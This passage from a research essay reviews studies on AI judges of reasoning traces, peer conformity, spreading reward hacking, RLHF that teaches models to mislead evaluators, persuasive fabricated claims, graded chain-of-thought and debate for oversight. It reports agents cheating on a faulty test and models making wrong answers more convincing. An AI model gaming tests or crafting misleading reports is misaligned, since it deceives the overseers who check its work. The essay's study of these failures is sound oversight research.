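Explanations may discourage even this much checking. Participants opened sources for 28% of the answers that came with sources alone and about 24% of those that also had an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues suggest putting the sources above the explanation so that people see them first. For the payment diagnosis, the logs of the 200 runs would go at the top of the page, above the sender's account of them.

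## Do AI models judge answers better when they see another model's reasoning?

The second agent in the payment case is a language model, and so are many of the graders that score other models' answers. A model may read a long trace more thoroughly than an engineer would. But it may also have learned the same errors as the sender, and then it won't notice them in the trace.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi tested whether models judge answers better when they see another model's reasoning. Ten models judged answers to 500 questions from each of four sets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA ask for facts, and each HotpotQA question requires several. GSM8K and MATH500 contain school and competition mathematics. Each judge saw a question and an answer, with or without the reasoning that led to it. Without first writing out any reasoning of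 its own, the judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise.

### Lenient judges and strict judges

In the main experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and only 116 of its 500 answers to Natural Questions (23.2%) were right. Tu and colleagues define "overconfidence" as the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, but their columns add up only if the figures are shares of all answers. When Qwen3-8B judged the answers without the trace, its reported overconfidence was 38.2%. Dividing that by the 76.8% of answers that were wrong gives a false acceptance rate of 50%. The table gives the converted rates for six of the ten judges.

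| Judge | *a*, answer only | *b*, answer only | *a*/*b* | *a*, with trace | *b*, with trace | *a*/*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 50% | 1.7 | 96% | 86% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 58% | 1.6 | 94% | 74% | 1.3 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 75% | 19% | 3.9 | 85% | 57% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 30% | 2.9 | 83% | 29% | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% | 45% | 2.0 | 75% | 23% | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 29% | 3.2 | 56% | 8% | 7.4 |

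Tu and colleagues class the last three judges as strong and the other seven as weak. The ratio fell for all seven weak judges when they saw the traces, and it fell most for GLM-4-Z1-32B. That model had the highest ratio of the ten when it saw only the answers, but it accepted three times as many wrong answers when it also saw the traces.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its acceptances became much better evidence that an answer was right, but it rejected 44% of the right answers instead of 9%. Its rejections therefore became weaker evidence that an answer was wrong, with a ratio of 0.48 instead of 0.13.

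Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use the reasoning as evidence. To me, it looks more like the traces made Claude stricter.

Claude's accuracy rose from 76% to 84% when it saw the traces, but 77% of the answers were wrong, which favors a stricter judge. If half the answers had been right, Claude's same rates of accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones would have given 81% accuracy without the traces and 74% with them. Discriminability (*d′*) fell from 1.88 to 1.59 for Claude and fell at least slightly for all ten judges. With only 116 right answers, the drops for the strong judges could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

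The judges' instructions may partly explain their strictness. Traces from small models are full of second thoughts, and the judges were told to say "certain" only if they were sure. One trace about when Toyota first came to the United States gives 1958 as the answer but mentions that some sources might say 1957, which is correct. A judge that rejected the answer because of this doubt would have been right, but correct answers can come with similar doubts. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 32% of correct answers with the trace, compared with 62% without it, and its overall accuracy fell by about two points.

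### Why easy questions hide the problem

Accuracy is a poor measure of judgment on GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were right, because a judge that accepted every answer would score 94%. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, seeing the reasoning traces raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it then accepted 99% of all answers. It accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers without the traces and 26 with them. The ratio of its acceptance rate for right answers to its rate for wrong ones fell from 1.9 to 1.2.

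To remove this effect, Tu and colleagues built a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers from MATH500 and gave it to six of the judges. Five became less accurate when they saw the traces. Qwen3-14B fell from 80% to 56%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64% to 62%, and GPT-4o from 96% to 90%, because it accepted six wrong answers instead of one. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest judges, improved from 53% to 64% for no obvious reason.

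### When a stronger model writes the trace

The strong judges' caution depended on which model had written the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46% of its Natural Questions answers right, and all six judges that Tu and colleagues tested on those answers became far more lenient after seeing its traces. GPT-4o's false acceptance rate rose from 17% to 87%. Claude's rose from 12% to 63%, and its ratio fell from 7.9 to 1.2.

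Claude had rejected 88% of the wrong answers when it saw them without the traces, so it could usually tell they were wrong. Seeing the traces led it to abandon verdicts that were mostly correct. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when its answer is wrong. A company that tests its judge on a weak sender's traces could therefore be badly misled about how the judge will treat a strong sender's traces.

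### Padding and stray sentences

Tu and colleagues also altered traces to see what the judges were responding to. They inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, then replaced some or all of them with false versions. The answers stayed the same.

| Judge | Accepted with the original trace | With four true, irrelevant sentences at the start | With the false versions at the start |
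|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Most judges reacted strongly to the irrelevant sentences, but less so when the sentences came at the end. Falsehoods usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more of them had no consistent effect. Tu and colleagues don't report right and wrong answers separately here, but DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected nearly every right answer, because about 45% of the answers were right and it accepted only 1% of all answers after the true sentences were added. An irrelevant sentence about the Earth's orbit might suggest that the sender had malfunctioned, but it is a poor reason to reject so many correct answers.

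A longer message can persuade a model even when the added text is meaningless. In *Disagreements in Reasoning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that another model had already answered correctly. The receiver switched to the wrong answer in 46.3% of cases when it saw only the sender's argument, and in 65.8% when it also saw the sender's reasoning trace. It still switched in 62.3% of cases when the trace was replaced with meaningless padding of the same length, but in only 32.4% when the trace came from another model and didn't match the argument.

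Padding alone produced about four-fifths of the increase, which is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that logical coherence makes the traces persuasive. The results with mismatched traces do show that receivers noticed some of the content. Together with the results for stray sentences, this suggests that models are much quicker to notice text that doesn't belong than to notice errors in relevant text.

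This experiment measured only false acceptance, because every argument in it supported a wrong answer. A trace might have helped senders correct mistaken receivers just as much. The seven models ranged from Llama-3-8B to o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025 or earlier. Letting receivers think before answering made them harder to mislead, cutting the rate of switching by about 8% on average when the message had no trace and by about 30% when it had one. Tu and colleagues' judges could not think before answering, so their results may overstate how easily a judge that reasons first would be misled.

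### Resisting wrong peers and learning from right ones

An agent in a team often has its own answer before it reads anyone else's. It has to keep that answer when its peers are wrong and give it up when they are right. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured both abilities in 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, then again after reading that several peers all agreed on a different answer.

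Resistance is the share of a model's right answers that it keeps when its peers are wrong. Receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it replaces with the right one when its peers are right. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, resistance averaged 74.9% and receptivity 59.6%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, resistance was only 17.8% and receptivity was 94.3%. The models had little information besides their peers' responses, so they usually adopted their peers' answers, right or wrong.

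Hussain and Nielbo tested four previously proposed prompts for making models less conformist, and one of their own that told the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name. The results for all five, and for the unmodified prompt, lay close to a single line, with receptivity falling as resistance rose. The table compares two of these prompts with a sixth method, in which the model worked through the question before committing to an answer.

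| Method | Questions | Change in resistance | Change in receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, the strongest earlier method | MMLU | +7.9 points | −15.3 points |
| Deciding on the merits | MMLU | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning first | MMLU subjects where answers can be worked out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Reasoning first | MMLU subjects that rely on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| Reasoning first | GPQA | +4.7 | −10.0 |
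| Reasoning first | SimpleQA | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Telling a model to stand firm, or even to judge fairly, gives it no new information about which peers are right. The model can't tell from the exchange alone whether a confident peer is right or wrong, so the instruction can only make it lean more towards its own answer. Working out the answer does give the model new information, provided it can solve the problem. On GPQA, where the models averaged only 37% alone, their own derivations were often wrong too, and reasoning had the same effect as an instruction to stand firm.

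Hussain and Nielbo divided the MMLU subjects into the two groups after seeing the overall pattern, which is a reason for some caution. But a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way using only the written rule.

The peers' reasons had little effect. On MMLU, models switched from a right answer to the peers' wrong one 22.8% of the time when the peers gave only the answer and 24.9% of the time when they added a one-line rationale. Adding a statement of certainty lowered the rate to 18.6%. The number of peers mattered more, since a single wrong peer changed only 11.2% of right answers. However, the peers followed a script, and their one-line rationales were far shorter than a full reasoning trace.

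*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that neither step-by-step reasoning nor reflection reliably reduced harmful changes of mind while preserving helpful ones. It also found that unanimous wrong peers increased harmful changes much more than unanimous right peers increased helpful ones. Both increases were measured against a baseline in which the peers disagreed. The models had already seen the right answer from some of those peers, so much of the benefit of right peers may already have been in the baseline. The result therefore may not contradict Hussain and Nielbo, whose models adopted right answers more readily than they abandoned them.

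The second agent should therefore form its own diagnosis before reading the page, at least when it can test that diagnosis, so that it has something to compare the page with. When it can't, a prompt warning it about persuasive senders will probably lead it to reject some good diagnoses along with the bad ones. Zhao and colleagues found that such a warning reduced switching to wrong answers, but they didn't test how it affected switching to right ones.

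### Who the peers are

Models also respond to labels that carry no information about who is right. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. Labels placed the peers in the model's own group or another one, and the groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or "Group Blue" and "Group Green". Models switched to the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials without labels, 16.7% when the peers were from their own group, and 7.6% when the peers were from another group. The colour labels produced the sharpest drop, to 4.2% for peers from the other group.

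A peer who gave the right answer didn't always help. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the lone correct peer came from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these effects and halved conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%. But Soffer and colleagues tested only wrong majorities, so a model that ignored the other group appeared to judge well. If it was responding only to the group label, it would have ignored a correct majority just as readily.

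Calling the peers "safety-aligned" raised conformity to 19.6%, and saying they weren't lowered it to 6.2%. Those labels at least sound relevant, but they are much easier to fake than the record of past answers that Zhou and colleagues gave their models.

What a team's members say also affects judges outside the team. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), six models rated the same answers twice, once alone and once with the peer statements that the answering agent had read. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the peers it saw were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed. Two laboratories using different judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same team.

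The four open judges also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale, they gave known right answers an average of 3.91 and known wrong ones 2.32. When Guerra and colleagues gave them the correct answer for comparison, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. Having something to check against helped the judges a lot, as it does human readers. The peers in this study stated only their answers, so the study doesn't show how the judges would have reacted to reasons.

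### Example and argument

An agent that reads a teammate's work sees both what the teammate did and what it argued. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) separated the two in experiments on cheating. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task honestly. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone.

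Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submitted code. An automatic check marked each entry as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

To test the effect of argument, Vaid removed the labels from the record and added messages to the team's chat. When the cheater endorsed its approach in a message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. A warning from an honest agent, which named the faulty test and the rule, cut the number to 18. So arguments could influence these agents, but the cheater's argument had no effect beyond that of its example. That may be because agents could run the code and see that it passed.

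The warning worked much less well when the record marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Rejected cheats also had some influence. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations, that agents treat acceptance as permission and that they learn a method from the example, and there is evidence for both. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they saw no example and were told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The rejected cheats gave no permission but still showed agents how to pass the test.

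These agents were choosing actions rather than judging whether a claim was true, so the results can't be turned into *a* and *b*. But they do show a risk that checking a page's argument won't remove. If the payment sender's trace shows that it skipped the single-process runs and the company accepted its work, the next agent may learn to skip them too.

### Whether stronger models do better

The results for newer models are mixed, and they don't all measure the same thing. Most of Vaid's experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but an accepted cheat also increased cheating in every other OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for other Claude models, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

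GPT-5.6 Luna did much better as a judge of explanations. Cai and colleagues tested 14 judges on questions with images, and only Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not become more lenient when they saw plausible explanations. A model can evidently resist a teammate's explanation and still copy a teammate's behavior. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter, by almost the same amount whether the explanation supported the answer or was vacuous. This protects it from bad explanations but suggests that good ones didn't help it much either.

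Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of trust and scepticism in stronger Claude models. In one, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could catch the liar by comparing overlapping reports, but nobody had warned it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

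In the other test, four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts they all had favoured the wrong one. Each agent also had facts the others lacked, and the group could find the right option only by sharing those facts and taking them seriously. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

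Anthropic argues that simply making a model more sceptical would fix one of these failures by worsening the other, much as Hussain and Nielbo found with their prompts. But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so greater ability seems to reduce both failures at once. Neither test compared the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. Tu and colleagues did make that comparison, but the strongest judge they tested this way was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and DeepSeek-V3.1's traces misled it badly.

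## What happens when reasoning is trained to convince its reader

Suppose two senders give the second agent identical reports on the payment fault. The company trained one sender on whether its repairs worked and the other on whether reviewers approved its reports. The second agent should give both reports equal weight on any step it checks itself. On anything it takes on trust, it should give less weight to the report from the sender trained for approval, because that sender is more likely to have written an equally convincing report for a wrong diagnosis.

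### How rewarding approval makes errors more convincing

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a second model, the reward model, trained to predict what people approve of.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. It argues clumsily for 40 of its wrong answers and smoothly for the other 10. A grader approves 90% of the right answers, 20% of the clumsy errors and 70% of the smooth ones. Arguing smoothly for a wrong answer raises the model's chance of a reward from 20% to 70%, so training pushes it to argue smoothly whenever it is wrong.

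| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | *a*/*b* | All answers approved | Chance that an approved answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 3.0 | 60% | 75% |
| After training | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 1.3 | 80% | 56% |

A developer who watched only the approval rate would see a 20-point improvement, even though the model is no more accurate and the grader is no worse than before. If correctness were rewarded instead, neither kind of error would earn a reward, so the model would gain nothing by making its errors smooth. Rewarding approval also weakens the incentive to learn. Replacing a clumsy error with a right answer raises the chance of a reward by 70 points, but replacing a smooth error raises it by only 20.

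### Training on what human readers approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one built from judgments of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

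Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each argument and ten for each program. Their approval rose in every case, while the models' correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Mistaken judgments, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
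| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

In the first row, approval rose by 6 points and mistakes by 15.6, leaving evaluators less accurate than random guessing. If about half the answers were right throughout, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 22 points, and the share of right answers they accepted fell by about 10.

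After training, the reading model invented more believable statistics and defended one answer throughout, whereas before it had sometimes switched to defending the other. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

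Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone. Correctness rose, and false acceptance rose much less than under the other rewards. On the reading task, these models' arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This comparison is the most direct evidence that the choice of reward matters.

However, the experiment's training setup was unusual. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found that it cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 during training. They estimated that about 87% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. When a model can't find the right answer and its grader can't recognise it, the model has little to improve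 except its argument.

Chandna and his co-authors repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model that reasoned before answering. They gave the full story to both this model and the reward model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that cutting long texts is common outside the largest laboratories, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

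The critics are right that the original figures are weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. But they didn't repeat the human evaluation, and a model that is right 72% of the time could argue more convincingly for its wrong answers in the other 28%. The original result is still a fair warning about graders who can't see the evidence. A reviewer who approves the payment diagnosis without opening the logs is in the same position.

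### Training on what an AI judge approves

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern with an AI judge. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and then trained on those verdicts. Zhou kept it from reasoning at length before it answered, so it would often be wrong. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. In the run Zhou reports in most detail, false acceptance rose from 65% to 91%, and *a*/*b* fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. The inflation disappeared when Zhou replaced the model's verdicts with the answer key and changed nothing else.

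Judges that played no part in the training also accepted wrong answers more often. A Gemma model accepted 92% of them, up from 76%. A panel of models from three families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. So if the payment sender had learned to satisfy one reviewer, adding reviewers from other model families might not help much.

Zhou also works out how large the problem can get. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, then

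$$\text{approval rate}-\text{accuracy}=(1-p)\,b-p\,(1-a)$$

The gap between a model's approval rate and its accuracy *p* can't exceed 1 − *p*, so a model that is right 94% of the time can have a gap of at most 6 points. When Zhou let the model reason at length on a similar set of problems, it got 84% right and the gap after training was only about 9 points, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

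Telling the judge to recompute the answer left its false acceptance rate at 72%, but making it write down its own answer before using the one it was judging cut the rate to 1.2%. A judge that accepts only answers matching one it reached independently can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes itself, and this judge could solve 93% of the problems. On programming tasks, a weaker judge did slightly worse when it had to answer first, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Answering first is also slow if it means another six hours in the payment logs.

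Making the judge stricter creates a different problem. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that at the usual threshold, models learned 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions because a judge had rewarded those answers. A much stricter threshold cut this to about one, but out of every 100 new questions, the models then declined 20 to 44 that they could have answered correctly.

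### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding correctness alone avoids these problems but makes the reasoning harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model this way on school mathematics. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

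The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was right. The large model, the prover, was rewarded for convincing the verifier with right solutions when it played the "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it played the "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far.

In the invented example of training for approval, a smooth error earned the model a reward 70% of the time. In this setup, the helpful prover loses points for the same error, and the verifier trains on the sneaky prover's errors. The ideal result is a verifier that accepts every right solution from the helpful prover (*a* = 1) and no wrong one from any prover (*b* = 0). But Kirchner and colleagues could test only a limited set of attacks, which took longer to succeed in later rounds.

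After training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the model's before training, and many more of the solutions were right. These results give overall accuracy, so they don't show whether people accepted more right solutions or fewer wrong ones. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. A reader therefore benefits only if it knows the text came from the helpful prover.

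The method also made the model less accurate than training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested avoiding this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. Their solver got 57.0% of problems right, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They say part of that gap may exist because they didn't let the original method's prover reason before writing its solution.

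Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The rewritten text is also a post-hoc explanation, so it isn't a record of how the solver worked.

Both experiments needed an answer key for training, which nobody has for the hardest questions. Their results also don't show whether a particular answer is right when someone uses it. Zhang and colleagues point to a related method, Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, hand-written verifier queries the model about each answer at the time of use.

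### Persuasiveness and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what AI models do when their only aim is to be believed. In the study, 76,977 people in Britain discussed policy issues with one of 19 models. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive, and it also worked better than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values.

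The extra facts were often wrong. Evaluators rated 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o as accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. Most of the ratings came from an AI model with web search, which was checked against professional fact-checkers. Training had a similar but smaller effect. Using a reward model to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

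The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of producing so many claims. Telling a model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, and inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Costello and colleagues found that an accuracy instruction greatly weakened the case for conspiracy theories, but nearly all of those theories were false, whereas a model can argue for most policies without inventing anything.

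*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models and people, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

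Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims explained only 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

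Neither study gives values for *a* and *b*, because policy opinions aren't right or wrong answers. The limit on the AI also changed how much it wrote and how fast, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. Still, a reader of a long page full of specific figures should be careful not to treat the number of figures as support, because a sender rewarded for approval would learn to supply many of them.

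### Traces, summaries and final explanations

The final answer, including any explanation in it, is under the most pressure to convince because users and graders normally see it. The pressure on a summary of the reasoning trace is less clear, since readers rarely know how the developer trained the summarising model. If the developer rewarded that model for pleasing readers, it could soften or omit doubts that the trace expressed, even if no grader had ever seen the trace.

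Raw traces are supposed to be under the least optimisation pressure. In a March 2026 OpenAI post, Korbak, Carroll and Baker described an "ongoing commitment" not to apply such pressure directly to the traces of the company's most advanced reasoning models. If a grader reads the trace and the grader's score affects the reward, a model can increase its reward by writing thoughts the grader likes or by leaving out incriminating ones.

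The commitment has not always held. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses one case in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had built an automatic system to look for such mistakes, and it found that graders had been able to see the traces in some of the training of recent models. The review adds that Anthropic made the same kind of mistake, exposing traces in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Exposed traces don't necessarily become misleading, and OpenAI offered evidence that its own had not become less useful for monitoring. But a reader can't be sure from a company's policy alone that its traces were never graded.

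A model might also write with a grader in mind when no grader sees the trace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its trace about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning at least shows the reader that the model was thinking about its grader, which a polished final explanation would probably omit.

One reason Kirchner and colleagues gave for training a separate explanation instead of the trace is that pressure on the trace could teach a model to hide its intentions. But a trace shaped only by rewards for right answers can become very hard to follow, as their first experiment showed. If the second agent can get both texts, it could use the sender's page to find the lines worth checking, and search the trace for the two single-process runs missing from the page.

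## What experiments with debate have found

The second agent might miss the two single-process runs even if it searches the trace, so the company could have an opponent look for them. Researchers have tested arrangements like this since 2022, with both people and language models as judges.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Many of the early experiments, which Carro and colleagues review, used hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people didn't significantly improve other people's answers. In 2023, Michael and colleagues showed the passage to the debaters but not the judge, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges who couldn't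 see the passage, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

Debate has an advantage when the judge can't see the passage, because every genuine quotation is evidence the judge can't get any other way. A consultant will quote only the lines that favour its answer, while an opponent will quote the rest. A judge who can read the whole passage could find those lines without help, so debate is useful only if it points out something the judge would have missed or misunderstood.

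*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared tasks where the passage was hidden from the judge with tasks where the judge saw everything. Judges did better with a debate than when they answered directly if the passage was hidden, but the results were mixed if they saw everything. Debate still beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer to argue for.

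That comparison makes consultancy look worse than it needs to. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that the AI judge in an earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that does this whichever answer the consultant defends is right 90% of the time when the consultant has the right answer and 10% of the time when it has the wrong one. If the two cases are equally common, the judge's accuracy is 50%, and adding almost any opponent would improve on that. In ordinary use, an AI system argues for the answer it has reached, so if it is right 74% of the time, a judge that always believes it is also right 74% of the time.

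The payment case falls between the two situations. The second agent has access to the code and logs but doesn't have six hours to read them, so a pointer to the right log entry could be almost as useful as a quotation from a hidden text.

### A critic that may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) hid nothing from the judge and used a fairer form of consultancy. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid.

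The main measure was macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right answers and a score for recognising wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything does badly, even if most answers are right. For three of the five pairs of models, macro-F1 was 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The differences for the other two pairs, +1.4 and −0.2 points, were not significant. The published error counts give approximate acceptance rates for right answers (*a*) and wrong answers (*b*).

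| Debaters and judge | Problems | *a*, consultancy | *b*, consultancy | *a*/*b* | *a*, debate | *b*, debate | *a*/*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 95% | 61% | 1.6 | 95% | 33% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 99% | 49% | 2.0 | 100% | 22% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 96% | 70% | 1.4 | 99% | 47% | 2.1 |
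| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 93% | 42% | 2.2 | 95% | 42% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 84% | 38% | 2.2 | 88% | 43% | 2.1 |

For the first three pairs, the critic cut false acceptance by 23 to 28 points without making the judge reject more right answers. Few of the experiments with displayed reasoning have so clearly improved a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But these three judges had the most room to improve, since they accepted about half or more of the wrong answers under consultancy.

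Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge also has to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved, and neither held for the other two. The experiment covered only five pairs, and the most capable models were all among the successes, so it can't show which condition matters more, or whether both just reflect general ability.

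In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended within 3 points of the critic's, so the company could have done about as well by asking the critic for a verdict without using a judge. A judge is most useful when nobody can be sure that the critic is honest, and these critics got no reward for misleading anyone.

### Checking a critic's claim or repeating it

Elasky and colleagues measured checking by having a Claude Opus model review samples of the judges' explanations. The model counted a judge as checking if the judge did its own work, such as tracing the program or building a counterexample. The table gives the rates of checking among correct verdicts.

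| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
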